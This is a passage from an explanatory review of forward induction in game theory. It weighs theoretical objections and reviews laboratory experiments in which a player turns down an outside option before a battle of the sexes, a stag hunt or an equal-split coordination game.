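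Eric van Damme proposed a simpler requirement in 1989. If exactly one equilibrium of the game after entry pays Row more than the outside option, Row should enter and the players should reach that equilibrium. This gives the usual answers in the two examples, but it goes further in the following game, where Row can take 2 instead of entering:

| | Column: left | Column: center | Column: right |
|---|---|---|---|
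| **Row: up** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **Row: down** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

Up and left form the only equilibrium that gives Row more than 2, so van Damme would expect Row to enter and play up. But down could also give Row 3, so Column cannot rule it out by assuming Row is rational.

Hillas and Kohlberg think that Row could reasonably stay out. If Row thinks there is a one-third chance of left and a two-thirds chance of center, down has an expected payoff of 2, the same as staying out, while up has an expected payoff of only 1. If Row did enter, Column would then have no good reason to assume that Row planned to play up. The outcome in which Row stays out also passes Kohlberg and Mertens's test. Part of the disagreement may arise because Van Damme's requirement is about which outcomes are plausible, while Hillas and Kohlberg ask which ones players would have no reason to abandon.

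Equilibrium-based definitions can also rule out too much. Gul and Pearce describe a game in which two players can coordinate on 5 each or 1 each. A third player has no move in that coordination game but gains if they choose the worse equilibrium, and can throw away 1 before they play. Because the third player has no later choice to make, throwing away 1 cannot reveal one. A broad definition would still reject the sensible outcome, in which the two players get 5 each, because the third player would gain by throwing away 1 if doing so somehow persuaded them to switch.

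### Was it a mistake?

The most natural objection is that Row may have entered by accident. Harsanyi and Selten built their 1988 theory around small chances of error at every move. They also held that a subgame should have the same solution whether players begin there or reach it through earlier choices. On this view, the 2 that Row turned down no longer matters once Row has entered. The battle of the sexes is symmetric, so players who treat it as a separate game have no reason to favor Row. Row would earn only 0.75 in the randomising equilibrium, so Row would do better to take the 2.

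Even a small chance of error can matter a lot if few Rows enter deliberately. Column should play X only if at least 75% of the Rows who enter will also play X. Suppose 10 in every 100 Rows enter by mistake and then play Y. If the other 90 all enter to play X, Column should play X too. But if only 10 of those 90 enter, half of the entrants will play Y, so Column should play Y. The Rows who took the 2 would then have been right to do so. The same numbers apply to the stag hunt with an option of 3.5 if the Rows who enter by mistake play safe.

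Hillas and Kohlberg answer that if mistakes are possible, the description of the game should include them and their probabilities. A theory of games without mistakes can then also handle games with them. But they acknowledge that forward induction is no longer convincing if an unexpected move can mean that the player is irrational or has different payoffs from those in the table. This matters in the laboratory because an experimenter controls how much money people earn but not what else they care about. A participant might enter simply because taking the option seems boring.

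Backward rationalizability formalizes the view that past choices shouldn't matter. Column must believe that Row will act rationally from now on, but doesn't have to find a rational explanation for what Row has already done. In the battle of the sexes, Column can think that Row planned to take the 2, entered by mistake, and will now play Y, so both X and Y remain reasonable choices for Column. Under strong rationalizability, Column has to look for an explanation in which Row entered on purpose, and only X remains reasonable.

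Schipper and Zhou compare the two methods in several versions of the game. With a relevant option, only strong rationalizability requires Row to enter and both players to choose Row's favorite. When the option is worth less to Row than either equilibrium in which the players match, Row enters under both methods, and either player may choose either action.

*Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026) frames the disagreement as a choice between simple and convincing explanations. It considers a rule under which players assume no more departures from the expected strategies than they need to explain what they see. If Column expected Row to take the 2, and to play Y if Row did enter, then the simplest explanation for Row entering is that Row departed from the plan once and will still play Y. Forward induction suggests that Row departed twice, by entering and by intending to play X. That explanation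 is more complicated, but it gives Row a reason to enter.

Gul and Pearce raised a different objection, which does not rely on mistakes. Suppose that after Row enters, both players see a coin toss and expect to play X on heads and Y on tails. Entering then pays Row an average of (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, the same as the option. Row could rationally enter and still play Y half the time, so Column has no reason to insist on X after tails. A similar coin toss in the stag hunt pays Row an average of (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5. Gul and Pearce showed that in a broad class of games, public random events like this can preserve the outcomes that forward induction would otherwise rule out.

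They also considered an equilibrium in which Row enters with a very small probability. Entry would be rare but not unexpected, so Column would not need to explain it. The outcome would still be almost the same as if Row always took the option.

Govindan and Robson (1998), in *Forward induction, public randomization, and admissibility*, replied that this argument relies on weakly dominated strategies. In the coin-toss example, entering and following the coin can never average more than 2, and it averages less if Column does anything different, so Row never does worse by taking the 2. They found that Gul and Pearce's results no longer hold if players avoid such strategies. Whether that rescues forward induction depends on how consistently real players avoid them.

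Caution also creates difficulties, because a cautious player never completely rules out anything the other might do. *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025) notes that some strongly rationalizable strategies are not cautious. After a surprising move, an observer may have to decide whether to keep believing that the other player is cautious or that they are highly sophisticated.

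Shared expectations can also prevent the usual forward induction result, even if nobody makes mistakes. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, imagine a society with a "lady's choice convention", in which everyone takes it for granted that the woman will play her favorite. If Column is the woman, a rational Row who knows this will take the 2. If Row enters anyway, Column cannot explain it as a rational attempt to reach X, because the convention rules out Row believing that X is possible. She can therefore continue to play Y, and Row's decision to stay out is consistent with forward induction. The usual result returns if players consider every belief possible.

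People in an experiment may bring conventions with them or develop new ones over repeated rounds. If Column players have often insisted on Y, a Row player who enters may look stubborn or confused rather than confident.

### What would count as evidence?

The most informative experiment compares the same coordination game with no outside option, with an irrelevant one, and with a relevant one. If forward induction explains better coordination, the relevant option should move players toward the equilibrium that pays Row more than the option does, and the irrelevant option should make no difference.

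Comparing the relevant option only with the simultaneous game would leave other explanations open. Any option gives one player an extra decision, which could make that player seem to be the leader and make their favorite equilibrium a focal point. In the battle of the sexes, this could lead players to X even when the option is worth almost nothing. If an irrelevant option works as well as a relevant one, players are probably responding to the extra move rather than to what Row gave up.

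Even a difference in coordination between the relevant and irrelevant options could come from players sorting themselves. Rows who doubt Column take the sure payoff, so coordination could improve among the pairs that play even if Columns infer nothing from Row's choice. Columns' choices are therefore the best evidence, because Columns do not choose whether to enter. If they use forward induction, they should choose X, or the risky action, more often after seeing Row turn down a relevant option than an irrelevant one.

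The theory also predicts that Rows will enter when the option is relevant, because they should expect Columns to reason this way. If most Rows take the option instead and the few who enter coordinate perfectly, Columns may be using forward induction, but Rows are not counting on it. Good coordination among the entrants would then only partly support the theory.

Another test varies the size of the option within the relevant range. Under strong rationalizability, Row should enter whether the option is only slightly better than the worse equilibrium or almost as good as the better one. Schipper and Zhou show that level-k reasoning, in which players think only a limited number of steps ahead, can give different predictions for two options within this range.

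## Does turning down a safe payoff lead players to the predicted equilibrium?

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross, who ran the early simultaneous experiments, also added an outside option to a stag hunt in 1992 and to a battle of the sexes in 1993. In both games, when Row turned down an option large enough for the refusal to reveal Row's intentions, the pair usually reached the equilibrium that forward induction predicts. But in the battle of the sexes, an option too small to reveal anything also moved players toward that equilibrium, so forward induction can't be the whole explanation.

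### Better equilibria and favorite equilibria

Unlike the other game, the 4, 3, 0 stag hunt tests whether forward induction makes play more efficient. A pair earns a total of 8 in the efficient equilibrium and 6 in the safe one, and both players gain if an outside option moves them from the safe equilibrium to the efficient one.

In the 600/200 battle of the sexes, a pair earns 800 in either equilibrium, so neither is more efficient. The game can still show whether an outside option determines which equilibrium the players reach. Forward induction predicts the equilibrium Row prefers if Row has the option, and the one Column prefers if Column has it. The players gain if the option helps them match more often, but any visible rule about who gives way would help just as much, even a rule that the shorter player always does.

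In the battle of the sexes, Column might also refuse to go along, either out of resentment at getting 200 while Row gets 600 or in the hope that Row will back down.

Average earnings can mislead in both games because the experimenter pays for the outside option. Suppose an outside option in the 4, 3, 0 stag hunt pays each player 3.5. If every Row took it, each pair would earn 7 without coordinating, compared with 6 in the safe equilibrium. How many Rows enter and what happens after they do are more informative. If 60% of Rows entered and 80% of those pairs reached the efficient equilibrium, only 48% of all pairs would have reached it.

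### The stag hunt with an outside option

In *Forward induction in coordination games*, Cooper, De Jong and colleagues (1992) gave one player an outside option before a two-action game in which one equilibrium was better for both players. According to Blume and colleagues, players usually reached this efficient equilibrium when the first player turned down a relevant option. Without an option or communication, players in such stag hunts tend to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium.

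The same team used a stag hunt in a 1992 experiment on messages. The efficient equilibrium paid each player 200 more than the safe one, and the risky action was worthwhile only if a player was at least 80% confident that the partner would also take it. Payoffs of 1,000 for hunting together, 800 for playing safe and nothing for hunting alone would fit that description. In such a game, an option of 900 would be relevant and one of 700 irrelevant.

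Sorting among Rows alone can't explain this success, because a pair reaches the efficient equilibrium only if Column also takes the risk. In the experiments that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled, only 13% of players took the risky action by the eighth period when they needed to be 80% confident that their partner would take it too. If Columns had been that cautious in a game with an outside option, at most 13% of the pairs that played could have reached the efficient equilibrium, even if every Row took the risk. For that equilibrium to predominate, Columns must have become much more willing to take the risk.

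Forward induction predicts this kind of change, though the experiment tests only a simple form of it. Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2007), in *Forward induction and entry deterrence*, point out that forward induction and a simple dominance argument give the same answer here. Column only has to notice that entering and then playing safe would be a bad plan. We therefore can't tell from this result whether people also follow the equilibrium-based versions.

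The extra move could also have made the efficient equilibrium a focal point. This seems less of a worry in the stag hunt, because both players prefer the same equilibrium, so singling out Row doesn't settle any conflict between them. When Blume and colleagues offered players messages that cost more than they could possibly gain, the inefficient equilibrium still prevailed. Adding an option that no sensible player would use doesn't seem to be enough to improve coordination in a stag hunt.

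### The battle of the sexes with 300 on offer

In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) let Row choose between a sure 300 and a game whose two equilibria pay Row 600 and 200. The option was relevant because 300 lies between those two payoffs.

The experiment had 21 separate groups of participants. Each group played for 22 periods, and participants changed anonymous partners and alternated between the Row and Column positions. Play in the first 11 periods differed significantly from play in the last 11, and the team reported only the last 11. The results therefore come from people who had already played both positions, and may be a poor guide to what someone would infer the first time a partner turned down 300.

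Schipper and Zhou reanalyzed the published frequencies. Their figures can be set against the three steps of the forward induction argument, where X is again Row's favorite and Y is Column's:

| Step | Prediction | Choices that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row does not enter and then play Y | 98% of Rows |
| 2 | Column plays X after Row enters | 92% of Columns |
| 3 | Row enters and plays X | 78% of Rows |

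Of the remaining Rows, 20% took the 300 and about 2% entered and played Y, which could never pay more than 200. Almost all Rows avoided this obviously bad plan, and most Columns acted as if they expected Row to avoid it, but fewer Rows were willing to rely on Column to do so.

The Rows who stayed out were too cautious. Since 92% of Columns played X, a Row who entered and played X could expect about 552, roughly 250 more than the 300 from staying out. Playing X was also better for Columns. About 97% or 98% of the Rows who entered played X, so a Column could expect 195 from playing X but only 15 from playing Y.

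If Rows and Columns chose independently, about 90% of the pairs that played would have met at Row's favorite equilibrium. In the team's 1989 experiment with simultaneous play, less than 42% of pairs matched at one equilibrium or the other. Nearly all of the gain went to Row. Rows who entered could expect to earn about 540 and their partners about 180, compared with less than 168 for each player in 1989. When the Rows who took the safe 300 instead of playing are included, about 72% of all pairs reached Row's favorite.

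Sorting explains some of the change among Rows, but probably not all of it. In the simultaneous game from the same article, a little over 60% of players chose their own favorite. If the other Rows had all taken the 300 when it was available, about 60% of Rows would have entered and played X. In fact 78% did, so some Rows who would otherwise have given way must have become willing to insist on X. The change among Columns was much larger, from just under 40% playing X to 92%, and sorting can't explain it because Columns had no safe payoff to take.

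### How much reasoning do these choices require?

The high rate of entry is weaker evidence for the third step than it looks. A Row who thinks Column is equally likely to play X or Y expects 300 from entering and playing X, which is exactly what the option pays. A slightly more optimistic Row would therefore enter even without thinking about what Column might infer. If the option had paid 500, Row would have needed to be more than 83% confident that Column would play X, and entry would have been much better evidence that Row was counting on forward induction.

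Schipper and Zhou used level-k reasoning to look at how much thinking the Columns needed. Their model starts with level-1 players, who expect everyone else to choose at random:

- At level 1, Row is indifferent between taking the 300 and entering to play X. Column plays Y.
- At level 2, Row expects Column to play Y and takes the 300. Column expects a Row who enters to play X, and so plays X too.
- At level 3, Row expects Column to play X, so Row enters and plays X. Column expects Row to take the 300.

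Level-3 Columns do not expect Row to enter. In ordinary level-k reasoning, they can therefore play either action if Row does enter, since their choice makes no difference against a Row who stays out. In the version that Schipper and Zhou propose, Column looks for the highest level of reasoning that could explain the entry. A level-2 Row would have stayed out, so this Row must be at level 1 and intend to play X. Column should therefore play X too.

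The ordinary version fits every Column's choice at this level, but only because it allows both actions. The stricter version fits 92% of those choices. Schipper and Zhou conclude that 8% of Columns at this level of reasoning did not use forward induction.

The 92% is an upper limit on the share of Columns who used forward induction. A level-2 Column would also play X, without revising any belief about Row, and so would a Column who thought the player with the option should get their way. The team's other treatment gives good reason to think the true share was lower.

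### An option too small to reveal anything

In that treatment, the outside option paid Row less than either equilibrium did, so it was irrelevant. If forward induction were the only influence, play would have been much the same as in the simultaneous game.

Instead, as Brandts and colleagues describe the result, the low option affected play the same way as the high one. Cooper and colleagues found "only limited support" for forward induction. They argued that offering an option to just one player also created a focal point by making the two players different.

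Players can easily follow the rule "the player with the option gets their favorite" without working out what Row gave up. Under this rule, the outcome is the same whether the option is worth 100 or 300.

The rule was probably acceptable in this experiment because participants took turns being Row. Someone who gave way as Column could expect others to give way to them in later rounds. If everyone had followed the rule and always entered, participants with equal turns in each position would have averaged 400 per round, more than twice what players earned in the 1989 simultaneous game. Participants might be less willing to accept the rule if they always had to play Column. The same team also tried telling players that Row moved first while hiding the move from Column. This sets Row apart without giving Row anything to turn down.

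The low option may also have had an effect because Columns used a crude form of forward induction, thinking that anyone who gives up money must be hoping for a lot more. This doesn't follow when the option is worth less than either equilibrium, but some Columns may not have compared the payoffs. If so, the low option would be an imperfect control, since part of its effect would come from this mistaken inference.

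### How much of the effect is forward induction?

The share of Columns playing X rose by a little over 50 percentage points between the simultaneous game and the game with the 300 option. The correct forward induction argument can explain only the part of that rise beyond what a low option would produce. The rest must come from the focal point or something else that doesn't depend on the option's size.

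The focal point probably accounts for more than half of the rise, and forward induction for the rest. This is a rough estimate, based on how similar the effects of the two options were and on Cooper and colleagues' conclusion that the support for forward induction was limited. It also assumes that the two effects are additive, which they may not be. A relevant option could reinforce the focal point by giving Column a better reason to accept that Row should get their way.

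The estimate applies only to the battle of the sexes, where a focal point can settle a conflict between two equally good equilibria. Forward induction probably explains more of the effect in the stag hunt, because the players have no such conflict and Columns mainly need evidence that Row will take the risk.

The details of the game also matter. In *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction* (2015), players almost never reached the forward induction outcome. Balkenborg and Nagel contrast their game, in which an equal split was an obvious focal point, with the symmetric battle of the sexes, in which forward induction had predicted play well.

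### Were Columns returning a favor?

Quazi Shahriar, an economist who ran several follow-up experiments, considered whether Columns might be reacting to how Row had treated them. In the earlier experiments on the focal point, Column earned less if Row took the option than if the pair reached Row's favorite equilibrium. By entering, Row therefore gave Column a chance to earn more, and Column might have played X to return the favor. The focal point could then have been weaker than it seemed, or absent.

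Shahriar tested this in *The Power of An Outside Option that Generates a Focal Point* (2011) by removing the reason to reciprocate. Players still coordinated on Row's favorite much more than in the battle of the sexes without an option, and the focal point was stronger after the change. If Columns had been playing X mainly to return a favor, the effect should have shrunk. Shahriar concluded that the players' social preferences could not explain the high level of coordination, and that a focal point was the only remaining explanation.

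This makes the focal point a more convincing alternative explanation to forward induction, since it can guide play even when Column has no favor to return. It also means that researchers can't remove the problem just by changing what Column earns when Row takes the option.

Social preferences could also work against forward induction. In the earlier example with an option of 2, Column ends up 1 worse off if Row enters and both play X. An annoyed Column could play Y in response, giving up 1 to deprive Row of 3. This would count as a failure of forward induction in the experiment, even if Column had understood what Row was going to do.

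Shahriar (2013), in *Forward Induction and Other-regarding Preferences Arising from an Outside Option*, suggested that the payoffs in earlier studies might have provoked reactions that worked against the prediction, and hypothesized that forward induction would predict behavior better if the experimenter chose the option's payoffs to avoid this. The concern is fair because Column's payoff from the option shouldn't matter in theory, but a real Column may well compare it with what they get after Row enters.

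The original design offers the option to only one player. This makes the players unequal from the start, so forward induction and the focal point usually favor the same player. *An Experimental Test of the Robustness and the Power of Forward Induction* (Shahriar, 2014) dealt with the focal point more directly by varying the source of the inequality. Some treatments had unequal payoffs. In others, the game began fully symmetric, and the players became different only through what happened during play. Forward induction held up under these changes, and Shahriar concluded that the prediction was robust and powerful.

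These results are more favorable to forward induction than those from 1993. They show that its success doesn't depend on the experimenter singling out one player in advance. But they can't rule out focal points entirely. If two players start out the same and one then acts differently, both can see the difference, and it could become a reason for one of them to give way.

### When the first mover and forward induction favor different players

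A cleaner way to separate the explanations is to use a game in which they predict outcomes that favor different players. Brandts and colleagues did this with a game about two firms and a market with room for only one. They call the firm that moves first the incumbent and the other the entrant. A firm earns 120 if it is alone in the market, 60 if it stays out, and nothing if both compete.

Each firm can pay half of the cost before deciding whether to compete. The incumbent chooses first whether to pay early, and the entrant sees that choice before making its own. Both firms then decide simultaneously whether to compete. A firm that pays early and then stays out earns only 30, so paying early makes sense only for a firm that hopes to compete.

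Forward induction gives the advantage to the entrant. An entrant that pays in advance must be planning to compete, since it could have kept the money and earned 60 by staying out. The incumbent should then stay out to avoid earning nothing. An advance payment by the incumbent is less informative, because the incumbent might have paid hoping the entrant wouldn't, and it has a reason to change its plans once the entrant has paid too.

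A rule that the first mover should get their preferred outcome would favor the incumbent instead. In the experiment, 72 people in Barcelona played 25 periods with changing partners. They made only limited use of advance payments, and the incumbent was alone in the market three times as often as the entrant. Brandts and colleagues suggest that many players believed the first mover had an advantage and should win.

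Whether each firm had paid in advance still significantly affected who later competed. Forward induction seems to have influenced people's choices, but the first mover's perceived claim to the market influenced them more. That fits the battle of the sexes, where a player's special position seemed to matter at least as much as what they had turned down. The comparison is imperfect because the firms gave up money before competing, whereas Row could have taken a payoff instead of playing.

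### What else can an entrant reveal?

Turning down a sure payoff may also show that a player understands the game. Blume and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Andreas Blume and Uri Gneezy in which players could coordinate on a hard-to-spot focal point. A player who missed it had little chance of matching a partner except by luck, and even one who found it had to wonder whether the partner had too.

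A player who turns down an attractive outside option to play the coordination task has probably seen a good way to match and expects the partner to be able to see it too. The partner then has a reason to look harder for it. In the experiment, players did better when someone had turned down an attractive option to bring them into the game.

Blume and Gneezy called this cognitive forward induction, because the inference is about what Row has noticed rather than, as in the usual argument, which of two known equilibria Row prefers. As in the battle of the sexes, players with the outside option took it too often, so many pairs never got the chance to coordinate.

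## When do players not follow forward induction?

Most players in the early battle of the sexes with a 300 option did what forward induction predicts, but a focal point that favored the same outcome probably helped. In the game that Balkenborg and Nagel ran in Bonn in 1989 and 1990, the focal point favored a different outcome, and players almost never reached the one forward induction predicts.

### An equal split as the rival

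Reinhard Selten designed the basic game. Row could take 7, which left Column with 4, or enter this game, in which both choose simultaneously:

| | Column: unequal split | Column: equal split |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: unequal split** | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: equal split** | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |

If Row enters and then chooses the equal split, they get at most 6, which is less than the 7 they turned down. Column should therefore infer that Row is aiming for 9, and accept 3 rather than get nothing. Row should expect this and enter.

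But the equal split is a focal point, and it is also risk-dominant. When a mismatch pays nothing, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' payoffs, and 6 × 6 is more than 9 × 3. Harsanyi and Selten argue that a subgame has the same solution however players reach it. On that view, Column should insist on the equal split even after Row enters, so Row should take the 7 instead of entering.

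The 154 students played in 13 sessions of 50 rounds, with changing partners but fixed roles. In each round, chance decided whether Row had the option, so the same people played the game both with and without it. Row took the option in 88% of the rounds where it was available. In 7% of these rounds, Row entered and tried for the 9, and the pair reached the 9–3 split in under 2%.

| | No option | After Row turned down 7 |
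|---|---|---|
| Times played | 1,817 | 224 |
| Rows choosing the unequal split | 11% | 57% |
| Columns choosing the unequal split | 4% | 18% |
| Pairs reaching the unequal split | 1% | 13% |
| Pairs reaching the equal split | 86% | 38% |
| Pairs that missed each other | 13% | 49% |

The Rows who stayed out were right, because only 18% of Columns gave way, so entering and going for the 9 earned about 1.6 on average.

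More surprisingly, Columns were also right to hold out for the equal split. Accepting the unequal split pays Column more only if over two thirds of the Rows who enter are playing for it. Only 57% were, so accepting would have paid about 1.7 on average, compared with 2.6 for holding out. The other 43% had given up a sure 7 for at most 6, which Column is supposed to assume Row would never do. In the battle of the sexes with the 300 option, only 2% or 3% of entrants made a comparable choice. So few Rows in Bonn entered deliberately that the entries that gave up the 7 for less made the inference unreliable.

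The option had some effect on Columns, who accepted the unequal split more often after Row had turned down the 7. This difference is statistically significant across all 13 sessions, but not in the eight that used identical procedures. It counts against Harsanyi and Selten's principle, because the students played the same subgame differently depending on how they had reached it. Rows, however, tried for the 9 less often with the option (7% of rounds) than without it (11%), although forward induction gives them a reason to try more often.

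Experience mostly strengthened the pattern. In the first round, half of the pairs ended up somewhere other than the outside option (or the equal split, when there was no option). After round 15, that share never exceeded 13.5%. At the end of each session, the students wrote down complete plans for five more rounds. Columns planned to accept the unequal split more often in sessions where Rows had tried for it more often, but never often enough to make trying worthwhile. A group of persistent Rows might have changed what Columns expected, but each Row would have lost money in the meantime.

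### Fairness, limited reasoning and learning

Balkenborg and Nagel considered several explanations, starting with fairness. Some people would rather get nothing than accept 3 while someone else gets 9. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Estimates from experiments with this game suggest that 40–70% of people would reject a 9–3 split. If just over 22% of Columns felt that way, a Row who entered to get 9 would average less than 7.

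Taking this reasoning further gives a different prediction, though:

1. Columns who strongly dislike inequality refuse the unequal split.
2. Rows who want the 9 therefore stay out.
3. Every Column, including the selfish ones, should then expect an entrant to choose the equal split, and choose it too.
4. Rows who prefer 6–6 to 7–4 should therefore enter.

In this version, Column can infer from Row's entry that Row is fair-minded. Experiments in which people simply decide how much to give away suggest that about 20% of Rows might enter for this reason. Only about 5% entered and chose the equal split, although 89% of those who did matched their partner. The fairness models also allow an equilibrium in which every Row stays out, and this equilibrium fits the data better. Balkenborg and Nagel suggest that players didn't reach the fairer equilibrium because it requires too many steps of reasoning.

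Dislike of inequality also can't explain why forward induction worked elsewhere. In the battle of the sexes with the 300 option, Row's favorite equilibrium paid 600 and 200, the same three-to-one ratio as 9 and 3, and 92% of Columns went along with it. The difference may be that the battle of the sexes had no equal split. In small ultimatum games, people reject an 8–2 split more often when the proposer could have offered 5–5 than when the only alternative was 2–8. They seem to care about what the other person could have done instead, as well as about the payoffs.

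A simpler explanation is that players reason only one step ahead. If Row thinks Column is equally likely to choose either split, entering pays an average of 4.5 if Row goes for the 9 and 3 if Row chooses the equal split, so Row takes the 7. A Column who is equally unsure about Row expects 1.5 from the unequal split and 3 from the equal one. This explains the main result without appealing to fairness. Balkenborg and Nagel object that the same reasoning would keep Row out of a symmetric battle of the sexes in which forward induction had predicted play well. But this objection is weaker for the version with the 300 option, where the same reasoning leaves Row indifferent.

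Learning from experience leads to a similar result. In a model called fictitious play, players assume that others will keep choosing each action as often as they have so far. If players start by thinking both splits are equally likely, Row takes the 7 immediately and never finds out what would have happened after entry.

The same model explains why pairs without an option reach the equal split. At first, Row tries for the split that pays Row 9, and Column tries for the equal split, which pays each player 6. Suppose each starts as if they had already seen the other choose each split ten times. Row then switches after about five rounds, while Column would switch only after about ten, so they settle on the equal split.

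This model does not easily explain the experiments where players did converge on the forward induction outcome. Many learning models predict that players who also make random errors and experiment will eventually reach that outcome, though perhaps only after a very long time. Balkenborg and Nagel conclude that whether players see an outcome as fair or as a natural compromise affects what they learn and how quickly.

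### Failing to infer, or expecting too little?

Rows may stay out because Columns would not draw the right conclusion from entry, or because Rows wrongly expect that Columns would not. Schipper and Zhou tried to separate these possibilities using level-k reasoning. Level-1 players assume that others choose at random, and players at each higher level choose the best reply to the level below.

In strong level-k, Schipper and Zhou's stricter version, a player who sees an unexpected move looks for the highest level below their own that fits it. If no level fits, the player goes back to the original guess.

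The size of the option therefore matters. Suppose Row's favorite equilibrium in a battle of the sexes pays Row 5 and a mismatch pays nothing. If Column is equally likely to choose either action, Row earns 2.5 on average by entering and playing the favorite.

If the option pays 2, a level-1 Row enters. Columns at level 2 and above can therefore explain an entry, and they give way. Rows at level 3 and above expect this and enter.

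If the option pays 3, Rows at level 1 and above stay out. A Column who sees an entry looks for a level that would explain it, but the pessimistic starting guess leaves none, so Column returns to that guess and plays their own favorite. Rows are then right to stay out. Strong rationalizability, which lets players start with any belief, predicts entry with either option.

In the data from Evdokimov and Rustichini's *Forward induction* (2016), Columns drew the inference, but many Rows didn't rely on it. Row could take an option that paid both players 7, or enter a battle of the sexes that paid 10 to the player whose favorite they reached and 5 to the other. The experiment had 230 participants. Schipper and Zhou report that Rows stayed out in 62% of their choices and entered to play their favorite in 36%. Yet Columns chose Row's favorite 78% of the time, even though it would pay them at most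 5, less than the 7 they would have received if Row had stayed out.

A Row who expected Columns to split evenly would earn 5 on average from entering, so staying out made sense given that belief. At the actual rate, entering would have earned 7.8 on average, only 0.8 more than staying out. Rows were too pessimistic, but someone who disliked risk might have stayed out even with accurate expectations. Rows received no feedback about what Columns did, so they had little chance to correct their expectations.

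Schipper and Zhou conclude that an even starting guess describes Rows well but not most Columns. This fits Evdokimov and Rustichini's data but not the Bonn experiment, for which Schipper and Zhou appear to have swapped the two roles. They report that 43% of Columns chose the equal split after entry, but in the original data 43% was the share among Rows who entered, and the share among Columns was 82%. With the correct figures, the strong level-k model fits both roles in Bonn. Rows there were not underestimating Columns, since 88% of Rows stayed out and most Columns did choose the equal split.

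### What players were thinking

Choices alone can't show whether Column players gave way because they understood what Row had turned down, so Evdokimov and Rustichini also collected detailed reports of participants' reasoning. Many reports showed an excellent understanding of forward induction, and the participants who wrote them were more likely to act as it predicts than those who wrote about a first-mover advantage or reasoned in other ways.

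Only a small fraction of participants understood the argument but weren't confident that others would. Most of the Rows who stayed out therefore probably never worked through the argument, rather than working through it and deciding that they couldn't trust Columns to follow it. The reports could even overstate how common this reasoning is, because asking people to explain themselves may make them think harder.

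In another experiment, behavior that looked like forward induction turned out to have a simpler explanation. Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016), in *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, had 50 students in Groningen play games against a computer, with every move visible. The games raised the same question about how to interpret an earlier move, although they were not coordination games. The students knew that the program always chose its best reply to some plan they might have.

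In one game, the program could end play immediately and collect 3. If it continued and the student did too, it could then stop for 2 or continue again, with a chance of getting 4. Giving up 3 to collect 2 would make no sense, so under forward induction the student should expect the program to continue again, and should continue too. In another game, the program's payoffs were rearranged so that this argument no longer applied, and students continued less often. This seems at first to support forward induction.

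The students also played a shortened version of the first game that began with their own move. Since the program had not passed anything up, they should have stopped. But only six of the 50 continued more often in the full game than in the shortened one, while 24 did the opposite. Several students explained that they had considered whether the program would take a safe 2 or gamble for 4. They were thinking about the program's later choice rather than the 3 it had already passed up. Ghosh and colleagues therefore didn't regard the overall pattern as conclusive evidence of forward induction.

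### Entering to show that you know the answer

In the experiment with the hard-to-spot focal point from *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge* (Blume and Gneezy, 2010), each pair of players received a disk with five equal sectors, two black and three white. Each player picked a sector, and both earned $10 if they picked the same one. The experimenters rotated and flipped the disk at random, so players couldn't coordinate on a rule such as "choose the top one."

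If both players pick a black sector, they match half the time and earn $5 on average. But one white sector lies between the two black ones, and players who both notice it can match every time. 17 of 30 students started with this sector when they had to match their own earlier choice, compared with 11 of 30 when they had to match somebody else. Some people probably noticed this sector but doubted that their partner would.

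In later sessions, one member of each pair could take $6 instead of playing. The partner knew about this choice in only some cases.

| | Picked the distinctive sector after turning down $6 | Partners who picked it |
|---|---|---|
| Partner knew about the $6 | 24 of 41 (59%) | 45 of 77 (58%) |
| Partner did not know | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 80 (23%) |

This comparison deals with self-selection, because the players in the first column had turned down $6 in both versions. They still picked the distinctive sector more often when their partner knew what they had given up. The partners, who had no such option themselves, also picked it much more often when they knew. Blume and Gneezy suggest that wondering why someone would turn down $6 may have led some partners to notice the distinctive sector.

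However, 17 of the 41 players who turned down the $6 when their partner knew about it didn't pick the distinctive sector. Most of the 17 chose black, which could pay at most $5 on average. Blume and Gneezy think some may have liked the chance of winning $10.

Players with the option also entered only slightly more often when their partner would know (53% compared with 43%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Their caution was reasonable because, with 58% of partners picking the distinctive sector, even a player who knew the answer could expect only $5.84 from entering.

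### Steps, rivals and risk

Players seem more likely to follow forward induction when it takes little reasoning. Brandts and Holt (1995), in *Limitations of dominance and forward induction*, found no support for it except in a very simple game, where it gave the same answer as eliminating dominated strategies. People may be able to recognize a bad strategy but not follow a longer argument about what others will infer.

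How an experimenter presents the game may also matter. According to Balkenborg and Nagel, forward induction has predicted behavior well in some experiments where people chose in sequence, but poorly when people saw the same games as payoff tables. Watching someone turn down an option may make it easier to ask why they did.

But a short argument is not enough. The Bonn game requires the same three steps as the battle of the sexes with an outside option, and the first step again removes a plan that is obviously worse than staying out. The number of steps can't explain why so many more Columns gave way in the other two experiments:

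| Experiment | Row's option | Row's favorite equilibrium | Rival equilibrium | Confidence Row needs to enter | Rows who entered for their favorite | Columns who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 300 | 600, 200 | 200, 600 | 50% | 78% | 92% |
| Evdokimov and Rustichini | 7 | 10, 5 | 5, 10 | 70% | 36% | 78% |
| Balkenborg and Nagel | 7 | 9, 3 | 6, 6 | 78% | 7% | 18% |

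Between the first two experiments, the share of Rows who entered for their favorite fell by more than half, while the share of Columns who gave way fell much less. One would expect this if riskier entry mainly discourages Rows. The confidence Row needed was only slightly higher in Bonn than in Evdokimov and Rustichini's experiment, but far fewer Columns gave way. The equal split is the most likely reason, since it gave Columns an obvious alternative and a reason to think Row was asking for too much.

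These comparisons across laboratories can't settle the matter, because the experiments differed in other ways. In particular, participants in Bonn kept the same role throughout, while those in the other two experiments could switch. A Column who gave way in Bonn would never get a turn as Row, which may have made the 9–3 split harder to accept.

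## Do entry fees and auctions lift groups to better equilibria?

In the Bonn game, forward induction could succeed only if Columns accepted 3 while Row took 9. Effort games have no such conflict, because everyone agrees the highest effort is the best equilibrium. But a whole group, not just one partner, has to draw the same conclusion. Experimenters have tried to prompt that conclusion by charging for a place in the game, through a fixed fee or an auction.

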